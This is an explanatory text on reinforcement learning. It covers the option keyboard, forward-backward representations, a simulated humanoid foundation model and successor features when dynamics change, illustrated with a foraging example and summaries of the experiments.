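The original option keyboard can keep the same weights for several steps. Its stored behaviours are *options*, courses of action that each have a rule for when to stop. Barreto and colleagues add stopping to the list of actions and score it along with the others. The controller picks a set of weights, GPI chooses actions until stopping has the highest score, and then the controller picks again. The name comes from an analogy with a piano, where each stored option is a key and a set of weights that combines several options is a chord.

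The controller learns from the rewards the agent actually receives, using an ordinary method such as Q-learning. These rewards don't have to be weighted sums of the features. For example, if a need depends on how much the agent has already eaten, the controller can learn to change the weights as the agent's supply changes.

### Nutrients whose value depends on the supply

Barreto and colleagues tested this in a simulated *foraging world*, a grid of 12 by 12 cells whose opposite edges are joined. There are two nutrients and three kinds of food. One kind has a unit of the first nutrient, another has a unit of the second, and the third has a unit of each. The agent observes where the food is and how much of each nutrient the agent itself has. Every step uses up 0.05 units of each nutrient, so one unit lasts 20 steps.

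When the agent eats something, its reward is the amount of each nutrient in the food multiplied by how desirable that nutrient is at the time. In one scenario, each unit of the first nutrient was worth 1 as long as the agent's supply was no more than 10, and −1 above that. Each unit of the second was worth −1 up to a supply of 5, then 5 until the supply reached 25 (15 in another scenario). An agent with little of the second nutrient therefore had to accept some losses before it could gain from eating it. Fixed weights can't express these rewards because the value of each nutrient changes with the agent's supply.

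The keyboard had only two options, one that sought the first nutrient and one that sought the second. For each option, the agent learned how much of each nutrient that option would bring, which made four value functions. Each option ended once the agent had eaten something. The researchers trained the options for five million steps, although the learning curves suggested that less than a tenth as many would have been enough.

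The controller could choose among eight pairs of weights, made up of every pairing of −1, 0 and 1 except (0, 0). It could therefore make the agent seek, ignore or avoid each nutrient. With ten nutrients, storing a separate option for each combination of seeking, ignoring and avoiding would take 3¹⁰ = 59,049 options. A keyboard would need ten options and 100 value functions, though its controller would still have to learn which of the many combinations were useful.

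The researchers compared this agent with two others. One used Q-learning to choose among the four directions of movement, without any options. The other had a controller that could use only the two stored options, one at a time. Each agent played episodes of 300 steps using the best of four learning rates. The researchers averaged the results over 10 runs.

The two simpler agents did well in some scenarios and badly in others, and their relative performance changed a lot when the researchers altered the desirable ranges. The agent that could combine options matched or clearly outperformed both in every scenario.

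Simpler scenarios show where the advantage came from. When both nutrients were always desirable, the two stored options suited the task well, and combining them added little. When the first nutrient was always desirable and the second always harmful, the option for the first nutrient did less well. It was as likely to take mixed food, which now brought no net reward, as food containing only that nutrient, and it didn't avoid harmful food along the way. Combining the two options with weights of (1, −1) corrected both mistakes.

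The contrast was greatest when both nutrients became harmful above a certain supply. Over an episode, the agent uses up only 15 units of each nutrient. The agent with just the two options could only eat, so it spent most of its time with too much of both and did very badly. Adding any one combination with a negative weight improved its performance considerably. In this scenario the keyboard did no better than ordinary Q-learning, but the options it combined were nearly useless on their own.

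Barreto and colleagues used the same keyboard in every scenario but trained a new controller for each. The agent could seek one nutrient while avoiding the other without having practised this, because GPI derived the behaviour from the stored value functions. But it had to learn by trial and error the supply at which to start avoiding a nutrient. The experiment therefore shows that skills can be recombined zero-shot and that this speeds up learning a trade-off, but not that an agent can make the right trade-off when it first meets a new scenario.

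### Steering a robot with three directions

A second experiment tested the keyboard on a body that was harder to control, a simulated four-legged robot with eight joints to move. The robot had to reach a target that moved to a new place each time the robot reached it. The keyboard contained three options for walking in directions 120 degrees apart, and the controller could combine them to make the robot walk in other directions.

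Learning to reach the targets by controlling the joints directly was very slow, because the robot had to find a long sequence of suitable movements by chance before it received any reward. The three options made learning faster, and combining them improved the results considerably more. Controllers with more directions to choose from took longer to learn but performed better in the end. The robot mostly used a single option for directions close to one of the three it had practised, and relied on combinations for directions in between.

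The researchers also replaced GPI with a weighted sum of the options' separate values, as in the modular agents. They tried this with ordinary options and with options trained by *entropy-regularised* learning, which gives the agent a bonus for keeping its choices random. The original version of the summing method assumes this kind of training, and the researchers chose the training setting that suited the weighted sum best. GPI still did better with both kinds of options. The robot also generally walked farther in the direction set by the controller when it used GPI. This is some evidence that the faults of summed values also matter outside small mazes, although the researchers offered the weaker steering only as a possible explanation for the weighted sum's worse results.

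### A smaller store for the keyboard

A controller can make up for some missing policies, so a keyboard may need fewer stored policies than ordinary GPI. Alegre, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard*, gave an algorithm for choosing which policies to store. Their controller takes both the state and the task's weights as input, and can output different weights at every step.

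The algorithm starts with one policy, for example the best one for equal weights. It trains the controller on this store, using corner weights to select the mixtures, until it has tried every corner. It then looks for a mixture that the controller can't handle with the current store. If it finds one, it learns a new policy for that mixture, discards any stored policies that have become redundant, and trains the controller again. It stops when the controller can handle every corner weight.

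To test whether a mixture is out of reach, the algorithm looks for a state where another action would earn more than the controller's choice, even if the controller resumed control immediately afterwards. If such an action exists after the controller has learned as well as it can, no weights could have produced that action, so the store must lack a behaviour the mixture needs. In practice, the researchers estimated these gains from a sample of past experience. When several mixtures were out of reach, they chose the one with the largest average gain.

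Alegre and colleagues proved that the finished keyboard is optimal for every weighted sum of the features and never stores more policies than a convex coverage set contains. The proof assumes that the agent finds an optimal policy whenever it trains on a mixture, and that the controller finds an optimal way to use the stored policies whenever one exists. Neural networks don't guarantee either.

GPI has to use the task's own weights, so errors in the learned successor features can lead it to choose the wrong action. A controller's second advantage over GPI is that it can learn to avoid these mistakes, because it can use any weights that give the right action the highest score.

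The researchers compared the new algorithm with Alegre and colleagues' 2022 method over 15 runs in each environment. Both methods had the same amount of experience per round, but the new one had to use half of it to train the controller. In a task where a cart mines two kinds of ore while limiting fuel use, the keyboard came close to the best possible performance with only two or three stored policies. It also did better than the 2022 method in a simulated motorway, where the features were speed, keeping to the right-hand lane and avoiding lane changes.

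The largest differences came in a task where a robot arm had to pick up a block and place it according to its distances from several locations. The keyboard's lead over the 2022 method grew steadily as the number of locations rose from two to four, six and eight, as we would expect if complete stores become too large to learn. A version of the new algorithm that picked its training mixtures at random also caught up as the number of locations grew, because a keyboard with more features has more ways to combine its policies.

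The keyboard needs fewer policies because the controller now holds some of what the agent knows about compromises. The agent can act immediately on a new weighted sum, but it has already trained its controller on many others. Its success is therefore not directly comparable with that of an agent that has learned two policies and nothing about how to combine them.

### Tasks that are not weighted sums

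Alegre and colleagues also proved that the same set of stored behaviours can be enough for some tasks that no fixed weights can express. This holds when, in each state, the best action for the new task is also the best action for some weighted sum, which may differ from state to state.

They tested this on a grid with two types of item, five of each, where the agent had to collect every item of one type before touching the other. Fixed weights can't express this rule, because the second type is bad at first and good later. But a controller can begin with weights that favour the first type and penalise the second, then change them once the first type is gone. As in the foraging world, the agent reused its stored policies but had to train a new controller on the task. It succeeded. An agent with Alver and Precup's store also succeeded but took longer, and a standard deep Q-learning agent without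 stored policies failed.

That failure may be due more to the amount of training than to the task. Alver and Precup had used a similar task, and their deep Q-learning agent did learn it. Its final performance served as the standard for the other agents, and their own agent reached that level faster. So stored policies clearly reduce the experience needed here, but other agents can learn such tasks without them.

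Even a complete store and a perfect controller can't solve every task. Fixed weights never sent the forager to the poorer melons, with 0.4 each of food and water, even if it needed a little of both to survive. A controller doesn't help if those melons, the berries, the pool and an empty cave are all one step away. The melons' features are then an average of the other three options' features, weighted 0.4 for the berries, 0.4 for the pool and 0.2 for the cave. Whatever weights the controller chooses, the melons' score is the same average of the other three scores, so at least one of those scores is as high. Alegre and colleagues use a small example with four choices to prove that such tasks exist.

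Barreto and colleagues describe the same limitation in terms of logic. When the features record whether something happens and the weights are positive, a combination of two goals lies somewhere between "one or the other" and "both". The agent gets more reward for achieving both goals, but it also gets some for achieving only one, whatever positive weights are used.

### When no weights lead to the melons

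In the forager's original map, where the middle corridor leads only to the melons, the problem is that a policy is missing. Suppose it has stored the two seekers and its controller chooses weights a for food and b for water, positive or negative. At S, the scores are:

| Move | Highest score under the two seekers |
|---|---|
| Left | the larger of 0.9a and 0.729b |
| Middle | the larger of 0.729a and 0.729b |
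| Right | the larger of 0.729a and 0.9b |

If the middle scores 0.729b, the left scores at least as much, because 0.729b is also one of its two options. If the middle scores 0.729a, the right scores at least as much for the same reason. So no weights can make the forager strictly prefer the middle corridor. The controller can at most produce a tie, which happens when neither weight is positive, and then the outcome depends on how the forager breaks ties.

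The controller can change how much the forager values what the seekers' successor features predict, but it can't add the melons to those predictions.

The 2025 algorithm would detect this on its own. It would start with the policy for equal needs, which goes to the melons, and then find that its controller couldn't reliably choose the left corridor when only food mattered or the right corridor when only water did. If the forager stores only two of the three policies, whichever two they are, no weights make it strictly prefer the third policy's corridor. Alegre and colleagues give environments made of independent corridors as an example where a keyboard doesn't reduce the number of policies needed, and the forager would end up with all three, just as it does with GPI.

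## Learned features and the simulated humanoid

A forager whose only features are food and water can't learn to value a warm rock. Its designers could add a feature for warmth, but they would have to do the same for every other need they hadn't foreseen. Alternatively, the forager can explore without rewards and learn features that describe where its behaviour can take it. If it can predict its visits to the rock, it can go there as soon as the rock becomes valuable, even if nobody thought of warmth during training.

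*Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (Touati and Ollivier, 2021) turned this idea into a method called the *forward-backward representation*. The method can in principle cover every possible reward in an environment, which makes it the strongest answer to the objection that successor features serve only the goals their designers chose. But in practice it has to compress the environment into a list of limited length, so it loses some goals.

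### Predicting visits instead of features

Successor features predict the totals of a few chosen quantities. A *successor measure* predicts visits to every part of the environment. It extends Dayan's successor representation from single states to regions, because in a continuous space the chance of landing on any exact point is usually zero. For a region X, the successor measure of a policy π is

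M^π(s, a, X) = P(s₁ in X) + γP(s₂ in X) + γ²P(s₃ in X) + …

Here s₁ is the first state the agent reaches after taking action a in state s, and P is the probability given that it follows π from then on. When the forager steps from S into the middle corridor and goes on to the melons, the measure is 1 for the corridor, 0.9 for the melons and 0 everywhere else. As with Dayan's representation, weighting these visits by the rewards gives the action value.

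The agent can't store this measure for every policy, start and destination, so Touati and Ollivier approximate it with two neural networks. The *forward* network F takes a state, an action and a list of numbers z that identifies a policy, much as in universal successor features approximators. It outputs d numbers that summarise where the policy will lead. The *backward* network B takes a place x and outputs d numbers that summarise how an agent can get there. The agent trains the two networks so that

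F(s, a, z)·B(x) ≈ M^π_z(s, a, x) / ρ(x)

where π_z is the policy that z identifies and ρ(x) is the share of the training data that the agent recorded at x.

Training needs only recorded moves, without rewards. At each update, the learner picks a random z, a recorded move from s to s′, and an unrelated place x from the data. It then adjusts the networks to reduce

(F(s, a, z)·B(x) − γF(s′, a′, z)·B(x))² − 2F(s, a, z)·B(s′)

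where a′ is what π_z would do in s′. The squared term brings the prediction for x into line with the discounted prediction from the next state. The last term raises the prediction for s′, the place the agent actually reached.

The learner also pushes B towards a standard form, in which its entries are uncorrelated and each has a mean square of 1 over the training data. If we multiply both sides of the approximation by ρ(x)B(x) and add up over all places, the left-hand side then becomes F itself:

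F(s, a, z) ≈ the sum over all places x of M^π_z(s, a, x)B(x)

This is the discounted total of B that the agent will collect, so F gives the successor features of π_z when B supplies the features. The new element is that the agent has learned both F and B from its own movements.

### From sampled rewards to a policy

When a new task arrives, the agent needs its reward at a sample of places x₁, …, x_n from the training data. It computes the *task vector* by weighting B at each place by the reward there and taking the average:

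z = (r₁B(x₁) + r₂B(x₂) + … + r_nB(x_n)) / n

Ollivier (2025), in *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?*, gives the general least-squares formula for any features φ:

w = (E[φφᵀ])⁻¹ E[rφ]

The first factor corrects for features that overlap or differ in scale. When B is in its standard form, this factor has no effect and the formula reduces to the plain average above. The task vector is therefore fitted in the same way as the forager's weights for warmth, with learned features in place of food and water.

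The agent then runs the policy

π_z(s) = the action a that maximises F(s, a, z)·z

This policy is optimal when the networks are exact. The action values of π_z on the new task are F(s, a, z) multiplied by the average of rB, which is z, so π_z always takes the action with the highest value under π_z itself. Bellman's improvement step would leave such a policy unchanged, which happens only when a policy is already optimal.

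Suppose one recorded move in 25 ends at the melons, and B has a separate entry for each place. The melon entry of B is then 5 at the melons and 0 elsewhere, so its mean square is 1. If warmth at the melons brings a reward of 1, the melon entry of z is 5/25, or 0.2. For a step into the middle corridor under a policy that goes on to the melons, the melon entry of F is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. Multiplying the melon entries of F and z gives 0.9, the correct return. The same calculation works for the warm rock at the end of a fourth corridor, provided the forager went there during training.

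If the designers know the reward in advance, they can skip the sampling. To send the agent to a place g, they set z = B(g). To make it avoid a place on the way, they subtract a multiple of B at that place.

### One policy instead of a search

Where GPI chooses afresh among its stored policies at every step, the forward-backward agent computes one task vector and follows one policy. Touati and Ollivier prove a formula that connects the two methods:

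Q*(s, a) = the maximum over all z′ of F(s, a, z′)·z

On the right, z describes the new task and z′ ranges over every policy the network can represent. Restricting z′ to a finite list gives GPI. If the networks are exact, the maximum is at z′ = z, so the agent doesn't need to search. Touati and Ollivier suggest searching a finite list when z is far from the vectors used in training, but they didn't need to in their own experiments.

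The single policy also meets the strict sense of "zero-shot" that Di Ventura and colleagues propose, while GPI's search does not. However, much of the work happens during training. GPI had only the two seekers in its store, so it had to construct a compromise for equal needs. A forward-backward forager would have trained policies for many random task vectors, some close to equal needs, before anyone gave it a reward, so it may already have learned the policy it uses for the new task.

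The guarantees also differ. GPI's guarantee depends on accurate scores for the stored policies, while the forward-backward agent's depends on accurate predictions for the new z. If, for every state and first action, the product F·B differs from the true value by at most ε on average over the training data, the agent's loss is at most 3ε/(1 − γ) times the largest reward. At a discount of 0.9, that limit is 30ε times the largest reward.

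Touati and Ollivier tested the method in two mazes, on a simulated robot arm and in the video game Ms. Pac-Man. On tasks of reaching randomly chosen places, performance rose with the number of entries d, and the best setting matched agents trained specifically to reach goals. With the same networks, the agent could also avoid forbidden places added after training, go to the nearer of two equal rewards, and weigh a small reward close by against a large one far away. Touati and Ollivier show only sample routes for these additional tasks and don't measure how often the agent chose well.

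Even when the features were learned, the designers still had some influence. In Ms. Pac-Man, they made B depend only on the player's position, so the agent could pursue any reward based solely on position, but no other rewards.

### A humanoid trained on recorded movement

An agent can easily explore a maze by moving at random, but a simulated human body that moves its joints at random mostly falls over. To address this, Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025) combined the forward-backward method with recordings of human movement in their paper *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*. Researchers call such a system a *behavioural foundation model*, by analogy with large language models, because it is trained without a particular task and can then carry out many tasks on request.

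The humanoid has 23 movable body parts. It receives 358 numbers about its posture and motion and sends out 69 control signals, 30 times a second. The training recordings contained 8,902 motions, about 29 hours in total, ranging from short runs to several minutes of dancing. They showed how the body moved but not which control signals would produce the movement, so the system had to find those by practising in the simulator for 30 million steps.

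The system turns each recorded motion into a task vector by averaging B over its frames. Another network, the *discriminator*, learns to distinguish the recorded motion from the humanoid's behaviour under the policy for that vector. Policies then train on both the usual score F·z and a bonus for behaviour that the discriminator classifies as recorded motion. The task vectors used in training come from recorded motions, postures the humanoid has reached during training, and random draws over the whole range.

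Tirinzoni and colleagues tested the system on 45 reward functions, 50 poses to reach, and motions to imitate, including 990 held out of training. They compared it with agents trained separately on each reward function, pose or motion.

| Test | Humanoid system | Agents trained on each task | Average ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return on the 45 rewards | 151.7 | 249.7 | 61% |
| Closeness to the target pose | 0.68 | 0.98 | 69% |
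| Success in reaching the pose | 48% | 98% | 48% |
| Success in tracking unseen motions | 83% | 94% | 88% |

For rewards and poses, the specialised agents' results are the best of five runs, while the humanoid system's are averages, so the comparison slightly favours the specialists. Tirinzoni and colleagues also give an overall figure of 73.4%, the average of seven ratios. Four of these come from tracking, the test closest to the system's training. Weighting rewards, poses and tracking equally gives about 68%. A later version with 288 million parameters instead of 25 million raised the ratio on rewards to 72% and success in reaching poses to 66%.

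61% is a strong result for a system that had never trained on these rewards. The system took about 12 seconds to label stored experience with the new reward, compute the task vector and act out a ten-second episode. A planning method with access to the true simulator earned about 18% more reward but needed at least half an hour per episode.

The returns also don't measure how human-like the movement looks. Fifty human evaluators watched clips of the system and of the specialised agents. On the reward tasks, they judged both about equally successful, but found the system more human-like in 83% of cases and the specialists in 4%. A reward for moving forward doesn't specify how to move, whereas the recordings do, so some of the lost return may be due to more natural movement.

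When the researchers trained the policies only on the imitation bonus, without F·z, the policies did worse on both rewards and tracking, so the recordings alone don't explain the results. The researchers also trained a forward-backward learner on all 30 million steps that the full system had collected, but with no imitation bonus and no practice of its own. It did substantially worse, so a large and varied dataset isn't enough either.

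The system performed poorly on behaviour far from the recordings, such as movements on the ground, and sometimes fell or stood in unnatural ways. It had no information about objects or its surroundings, so it couldn't find its way through a building or pick anything up. None of the three kinds of test measured how its behaviour changed as one goal became more important than another. The tests show that it can act on many new rewards in a familiar body and simulator, a wider range than the arm or the three-dimensional room allowed.

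### What a short list of features loses

The humanoid's shortfall has several possible causes. One is unavoidable, because any practical system in a continuous environment must use an inexact representation. Touati and Ollivier proved that an exact representation exists when d is at least the number of state-action pairs, and Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) proved in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* that no smaller d is enough. A continuous environment has infinitely many such pairs, so an exact representation would need infinitely many entries.

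Suppose that B gives the same output for the warm rock and for an icy puddle beside it, and that the forager's data contain equally many visits to each. If the reward is 1 at the rock and −1 at the puddle, the two cancel in the average, so z is 0 and the forager behaves as if there were no reward. The same happens if the rewards are 1,000 and −1,000, although a trip from S to the rock would now be worth 900. Zheng and colleagues use this kind of cancellation to prove that, for some rewards, the errors in the predicted values are arbitrarily large.

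Their result applies to an agent that must handle every possible reward, but an agent may need far less for the tasks it will actually meet. Touati and Ollivier give the example of a ring of places where the agent can step left, step right or stay put. Each place's two coordinates on a circle are enough to find the shortest way to any target, however many places the ring has. The same coordinates would be useless for a task with rewards and penalties at alternating places.

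Touati and Ollivier found, as they had expected, that a short list keeps broad, long-range differences but blurs local detail. In a four-room maze, an agent using 25 entries often stopped right next to its goal, while the blurring was much weaker with 75.

Ollivier later asked which features an agent should keep if it can have only d of them. He considered rewards drawn at random in three ways: independent noise everywhere, a single goal at a random place, or several rewards of random size and sign at scattered places. If the agent's policies stay close to a reference policy, such as the one that collected the data, the same features give the highest expected return for all three kinds of reward.

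The result depends on the *advantage* of an action, which is its value minus the average value of the reference policy's actions in the same state. Each possible reward function r has its own advantages A_r, and the best features are the rewards that maximise

‖A_r‖² / ‖r‖²

where the double bars measure average size over the training data. In plain terms, the agent should keep the patterns of reward for which its choice of action matters most. A reward that is the same everywhere would be a useless feature, because no action collects more of it than another.

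The best features also depend on how far ahead the agent looks. With a discount close to 1, they are patterns that vary slowly across the environment, such as whether the west of the meadow is warmer than the east. In a deterministic environment, they are the patterns that the operator Δ⁻¹ + (Δ⁻¹)* magnifies most. Here Δ is the identity minus the transition matrix of the reference policy, Δ⁻¹ sums over future steps under that policy, and the star marks its time-reversed counterpart. With a discount near 0, the agent needs fine detail because it only has to compare the immediate rewards of the available actions.

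The forward-backward method learns features that are close to these but not identical, and Ollivier thinks this may explain why it did well in earlier comparisons. He also proved that the usual measure of training error, the squared Bellman residual, can't be used to identify good features. For random goals or noise, its average depends only on the number of independent features. In an environment with 100 state-action pairs, for example, any 10 independent features give the same average residual.

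This result is about averages over random rewards. An animal's needs aren't random, and a feature that is worthless on average may be the one that keeps it alive. The result also assumes that policies stay close to the reference policy, which excludes the large changes in behaviour that a new need can require. Ollivier doesn't give an algorithm for learning the best features, so his paper doesn't show how much the humanoid would gain from them.

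### Trouble in training

A second cause of the shortfall is that F and the policies depend on each other. When an agent evaluates one fixed policy, each round of updates reduces the largest error to at most γ times its previous value, so the estimates converge. In the forward-backward method, changing F also changes the policies that F is supposed to describe. Zheng and colleagues proved that the usual guarantee doesn't apply, but left open whether the method converges for some other reason.

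They tried it in an environment with three states and three actions, where they could calculate the right answers. After 100,000 updates, the error in the predicted visits had levelled off at about 0.04. That much error is surprising in so small an environment, though it isn't disastrous for behaviour.

To remedy this, they predict visits only for the policy that collected the data. Given a new reward, the agent chooses each action assuming it will follow that policy afterwards, which is GPI with a single stored policy. In the three-state environment, the errors fell below one ten-millionth, but the target was also easier because it no longer involved the best policy for every task.

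One stored policy can be enough, as the forager shows. Suppose its data come from wandering, with an equal chance of entering each corridor from S and of going on or turning back once inside. When hunger and thirst are equal, a step into the middle corridor scores 0.49 and a step to either side scores 0.40, so the forager goes to the melons, which it missed when it had two purposeful policies stored. On this map, the wandering policy leads to the best choice for any mixture of hunger and thirst, because a wanderer visits every place some of the time.

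Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that this can fail when the best behaviour is more than one step of improvement away from the data. If the middle corridor also had three burrows where the day ended with nothing, a wanderer would seldom reach the melons. The middle would score 0.17 and the sides 0.34, so the forager would settle for the berries or the pool.

In ten sets of simulated tasks with various bodies, mazes and objects, their simpler method scored on average about 1.4 times as high as the forward-backward method, though their abstract gives the gain as 24%. Much of the 1.4-fold average comes from a four-legged robot, whose score rose from 246 to 645. The simpler method did worse in two of the ten sets. Its success still suggests that training difficulties, as well as the length of the list, hold the original method back.

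### Looking for a better task vector

An agent may also learn a good policy but fail to select it. The formula for the task vector gives every recorded move the same weight, so places where the agent spent much of its training dominate the fit. Asadulaev, Bobrin and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* with a ring-shaped area where most of the data came from near the inner edge. When the rewards formed a square, two circles or a cross, the standard task vector reproduced only a smooth blur.

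They keep the trained networks as they are and search for a better z at test time. For each candidate, the networks estimate how much more often its policy would visit each recorded place than the data did:

visits under π_z / visits in the data ≈ (1 − γ)E[F(s₀, a₀, z)]·B(x)

where s₀ and a₀ are the agent's starting states and first actions. Weighting the recorded rewards by this ratio gives an estimate of the return, and the search moves z uphill on that estimate. Asadulaev and colleagues add safeguards that keep the ratios positive, discourage extreme ones, and hold z near its starting point.

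If we leave out the safeguards and multiply the ratio by the rewards, the estimate becomes (1 − γ)E[F(s₀, a₀, z)] times the original task vector, which is the score generalized policy evaluation would give the policy π_z. The search is therefore close to picking the best policy for a whole episode from a continuous range of stored policies. Like GPI, it may favour a policy whose value the networks overestimate. Consistent with this, shorter searches tended to work better than longer ones.

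On 16 movement tasks, the search raised the average return from 592.5 to 627.2, or about 6%. The gains varied widely. The return for a two-legged runner, the "cheetah", rose from 125 to 190, while a walking robot's return for running rose only from 454 to 456. Two earlier methods that gather new experience at test time averaged 616.9 and 585.8, so the extra experience didn't reliably help.

On eight harder sets of tasks with distant goals, the average success rate rose from 45% to 47%. All of this gain came from one set, a puzzle, where success rose from 0 to 14% with a very large spread. The standard task vector did slightly better on the other seven.

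These figures measure only what the search recovered, so the loss from choosing the wrong task vector could be larger. They also depend heavily on how researchers set up the original method. For a four-legged robot in a large maze, Asadulaev and colleagues report 68% success with the standard forward-backward agent, while Zheng and colleagues report 25%. For a robot arm moving a single cube, they report 31% and 2%, respectively. On both tasks, the gap between the two implementations is far larger than the gain from either group's fix.

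### Finding out what the reward is

Every task vector so far came from a known formula or from rewards already attached to stored experience. An animal with a new need has to find out what satisfies it. *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* (Bagot, Lefort and Matignon, 2026) studied this case, in which the agent learns a place's reward only by going there and receiving it.

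A standard recommendation is to explore for a while with some general-purpose policy and then compute z. Bagot and colleagues use the trained policies themselves to explore. At each step, the agent makes its best estimate ẑ of the task vector from the rewards so far, and then chooses the z that maximises

ψ(s; z)·ẑ + √β · ‖ψ(s; z)‖

The first term is the return the agent expects from the policy for z. The second term is large when that policy would collect features the agent has little evidence about, because the double bars here give more weight to poorly explored features. The number β sets how much the agent values exploring. If the forager has one feature per place and hasn't visited the rock since its needs changed, the second term is larger for policies that lead there. As evidence accumulates, the second term shrinks and the agent increasingly does what it believes is best.

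This exploration doesn't retrain the policies, but it takes time, and the agent may collect the wrong things while it explores. Bagot and colleagues tested the method only in a grid of 81 cells, as a proof of concept. They found that searching for the best z by gradient ascent was unstable, so they compared randomly drawn candidates instead. They have a formula for the total loss during exploration but no proof yet of how slowly it grows. The method also assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of the features plus noise. If the rock and the icy puddle have the same features, the forager won't learn to prefer the rock, however often it visits both.

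## When the surroundings change instead of the goals

Suppose a rock falls into the forager's left corridor, between L and the berries at A. The forager is hungry but not thirsty, so its weights are (1, 0), as they were when it learned the food seeker, and its features still express its goal. The best plan from S is now to walk to the melons for a return of 0.63. But the stored successor features for going left are still (0.9, 0), so the forager enters the left corridor. Going on from there still scores 1, so it continues and walks into the rock.

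Successor features add up the future features that a policy will encounter in one particular world. If that world changes, the totals can be wrong, and changing the weights doesn't correct them. Lowering the weight on food would make the missing berries less attractive, but it would also make the melons less attractive. Barreto and colleagues proposed the framework for rewards that change while the dynamics stay the same. With the rock in place, the GPI theorem remains true, but its error term ε has to account for the difference between the old world and the new one. A food seeker that kept pushing would collect nothing, so the score for continuing is too high by 1, and with an error of that size the theorem allows a loss of up to 20.

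Refitting the weights wouldn't reveal the problem either. Each time the forager hits the rock, it collects no food and receives no reward, which is what its weights predict for a step without food. The error is in ψ, which the forager has to relearn.

Suppose the forager updates both stored policies after every move, shifting the entry it has just used halfway towards its target. The first collision lowers the food seeker's entry for going on only from 1 to 0.95, because the target is calculated as if the next attempt will succeed. After five collisions the entry is 0.774, less than the 0.81 for turning back, so the forager returns to S. But the entry for going left from S is still 0.9, so it walks back into the corridor. If it breaks ties in favour of the middle, it hits the rock eight times and takes 28 moves to reach the melons, which are two moves from where it started.

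The rock wouldn't have affected a thirsty forager, because the route to the pool doesn't pass it. Improvements can be harder to notice than obstacles. If the rock had been there during training and later rolled away, the forager would keep walking to the melons, and nothing on the way would contradict its predictions.

### The same world under a different policy

Successor features also depend on the policy, even when the world stays the same. In *Advantages and Limitations of using Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, Lehnert, Tellex and Littman (2017) argued that this limits what a learner can carry between tasks. Their learner kept a single set of successor features as a starting point for each new task and had no stored policies to choose from.

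The test used a 10-by-10 grid with a reward of 1 at a goal cell and a 5% chance of slipping sideways. The features had a separate entry for every state and action, so they could express any reward exactly. On a single task, the successor-feature learner was slower than a comparable form of Q-learning because it had to learn the rewards as well as ψ. When the start and goal moved by one cell every 400 episodes, it lost much less performance than Q-learning. Keeping ψ also worked much better than starting from scratch.

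In a harder test, the goal moved among the four corners of the grid every 100 episodes. The learner with successor features averaged 34.5 steps per episode, compared with 99.5 for Q-learning. But both learners went back to moving almost entirely at random after each change, then gradually made fewer random moves. When Lehnert and colleagues kept the share of random moves at 30% and changed the goal every 400 episodes, the successor-feature learner mastered only the first goal. It ran out of time on the others and did well again only when a goal like the first one returned.

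Lehnert and colleagues concluded that successor features are "an unsuitable choice" for transfer between tasks with different best policies. That conclusion fits their learner but is too strong for one that uses GPI. A forager with a store keeps both the food seeker's and the water seeker's successor features, so it doesn't have to turn one set into the other, and both stay accurate when its needs change. After the rockfall, though, the food seeker's successor features are wrong even for the food seeker. Adding more policies from before the rockfall wouldn't help, since one outdated score can be enough to send the forager into the rock.

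### Relearning while the world drifts

Real surroundings often change gradually, as when a path becomes icy or a body gains weight. Chua, Precup and Richards (2026), in *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features*, studied this kind of change in a three-dimensional version of the four rooms and in simulated walking and running bodies. In the rooms, random actions replaced a slowly varying share of the agent's own. The bodies changed mass every ten episodes. The agents received no signal that anything had changed.

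Chua and colleagues found that agents whose surroundings change did better with methods that protect what a network has already learned than with methods that reset parts of it to keep it able to learn. The best results came from protecting successor features instead of action values, using several linked copies of the network's parameters. The first copy learns from each new experience and exchanges small corrections with a slower copy, which does the same with a still slower one. The fast copy can follow recent changes while the slow ones retain older knowledge.

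Part of the explanation may be that a drifting world often returns to conditions the agent has met before, so we can't infer much from the results about a sudden change such as a rockfall. These agents also adapt by continuing to learn, rather than by working out the right behaviour as soon as the surroundings change.

### Giving the agent a description of the dynamics

To act well at once, an agent needs some way to take the new dynamics into account. Nikulski and colleagues do this by treating dynamics much as Barreto and colleagues treat rewards. They write each transition probability as a weighted sum of fixed *transition features*, with weights p that describe the current world. A stored policy's score for an action is then

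Q = pᵀ τ(s, a, z, q) w

Here w and p are the current reward and dynamics weights, and z and q are the weights for which the stored policy is optimal. The *robust successor features* τ form a table with one row per transition feature and one column per reward feature. Multiplying the table by p gives expected feature totals, and multiplying those by w gives a value.

The score uses the new dynamics only for the first step, and the dynamics q under which the agent learned the policy for every step after that. Suppose the forager has two transition features, one for the open corridor and one for the blocked corridor, and knows that the corridor is now blocked. The food seeker's score for going on from L is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The calculation correctly includes one collision but then treats the corridor as clear. Turning back scores 0.81, so the forager still walks into the rock.

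Adding a policy learned with the rock in place isn't enough to prevent this. Its score for turning back, 0.567, is correct, but GPI takes the highest score, which is still the outdated 0.9. This is why the bound of Nikulski and colleagues gains two terms when the dynamics change. One is small if at least one stored policy comes from a similar world, while the other is small only if all of them do. For the hungry forager with its old policies, the second term alone is 3,600, although no policy can now earn more than 0.63 from S. During training, the method limits this problem by drawing its policies from tasks and dynamics close to the current ones.

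The experiments used a textbook grid of three rows and four columns, with a reward of 1 at one exit, −1 at another and a small penalty for every step. A move went in the intended direction with some probability and otherwise slipped to one side. When slips are likely, the agent should take a longer route that keeps away from the bad exit. If the penalty per step is large enough, it should leave by the nearest exit, even if that is the bad one.

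The researchers trained the full method in four environments, one for each combination of success probability (0.65 or 0.95) and penalty (0.02 or 0.2). The baseline, Borsa and colleagues' universal network, had the same training but no input for the dynamics. The researchers also trained two reduced versions of the new method, one in two environments that differed only in the penalty and the other in two that differed only in the slipping. They then evaluated all four methods on 620 combinations of slipping and penalty.

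| Learner | Average error in action values | States with the best action |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.063 | 93.6% |
| Universal network | 0.131 | 86.7% |
| Only the penalty varied in training | 0.186 | 86.8% |
| Only the slipping varied in training | 0.263 | 91.3% |

The universal network's errors were smallest when the chance of success was slightly below 0.8, close to the average of its training environments. It had learned predictions for a typical world and couldn't adjust them as the full method could, which is good evidence that a description of the dynamics helps. But the grid has only nine cells where the agent has to choose, so the difference in accuracy is less than one cell per setting.

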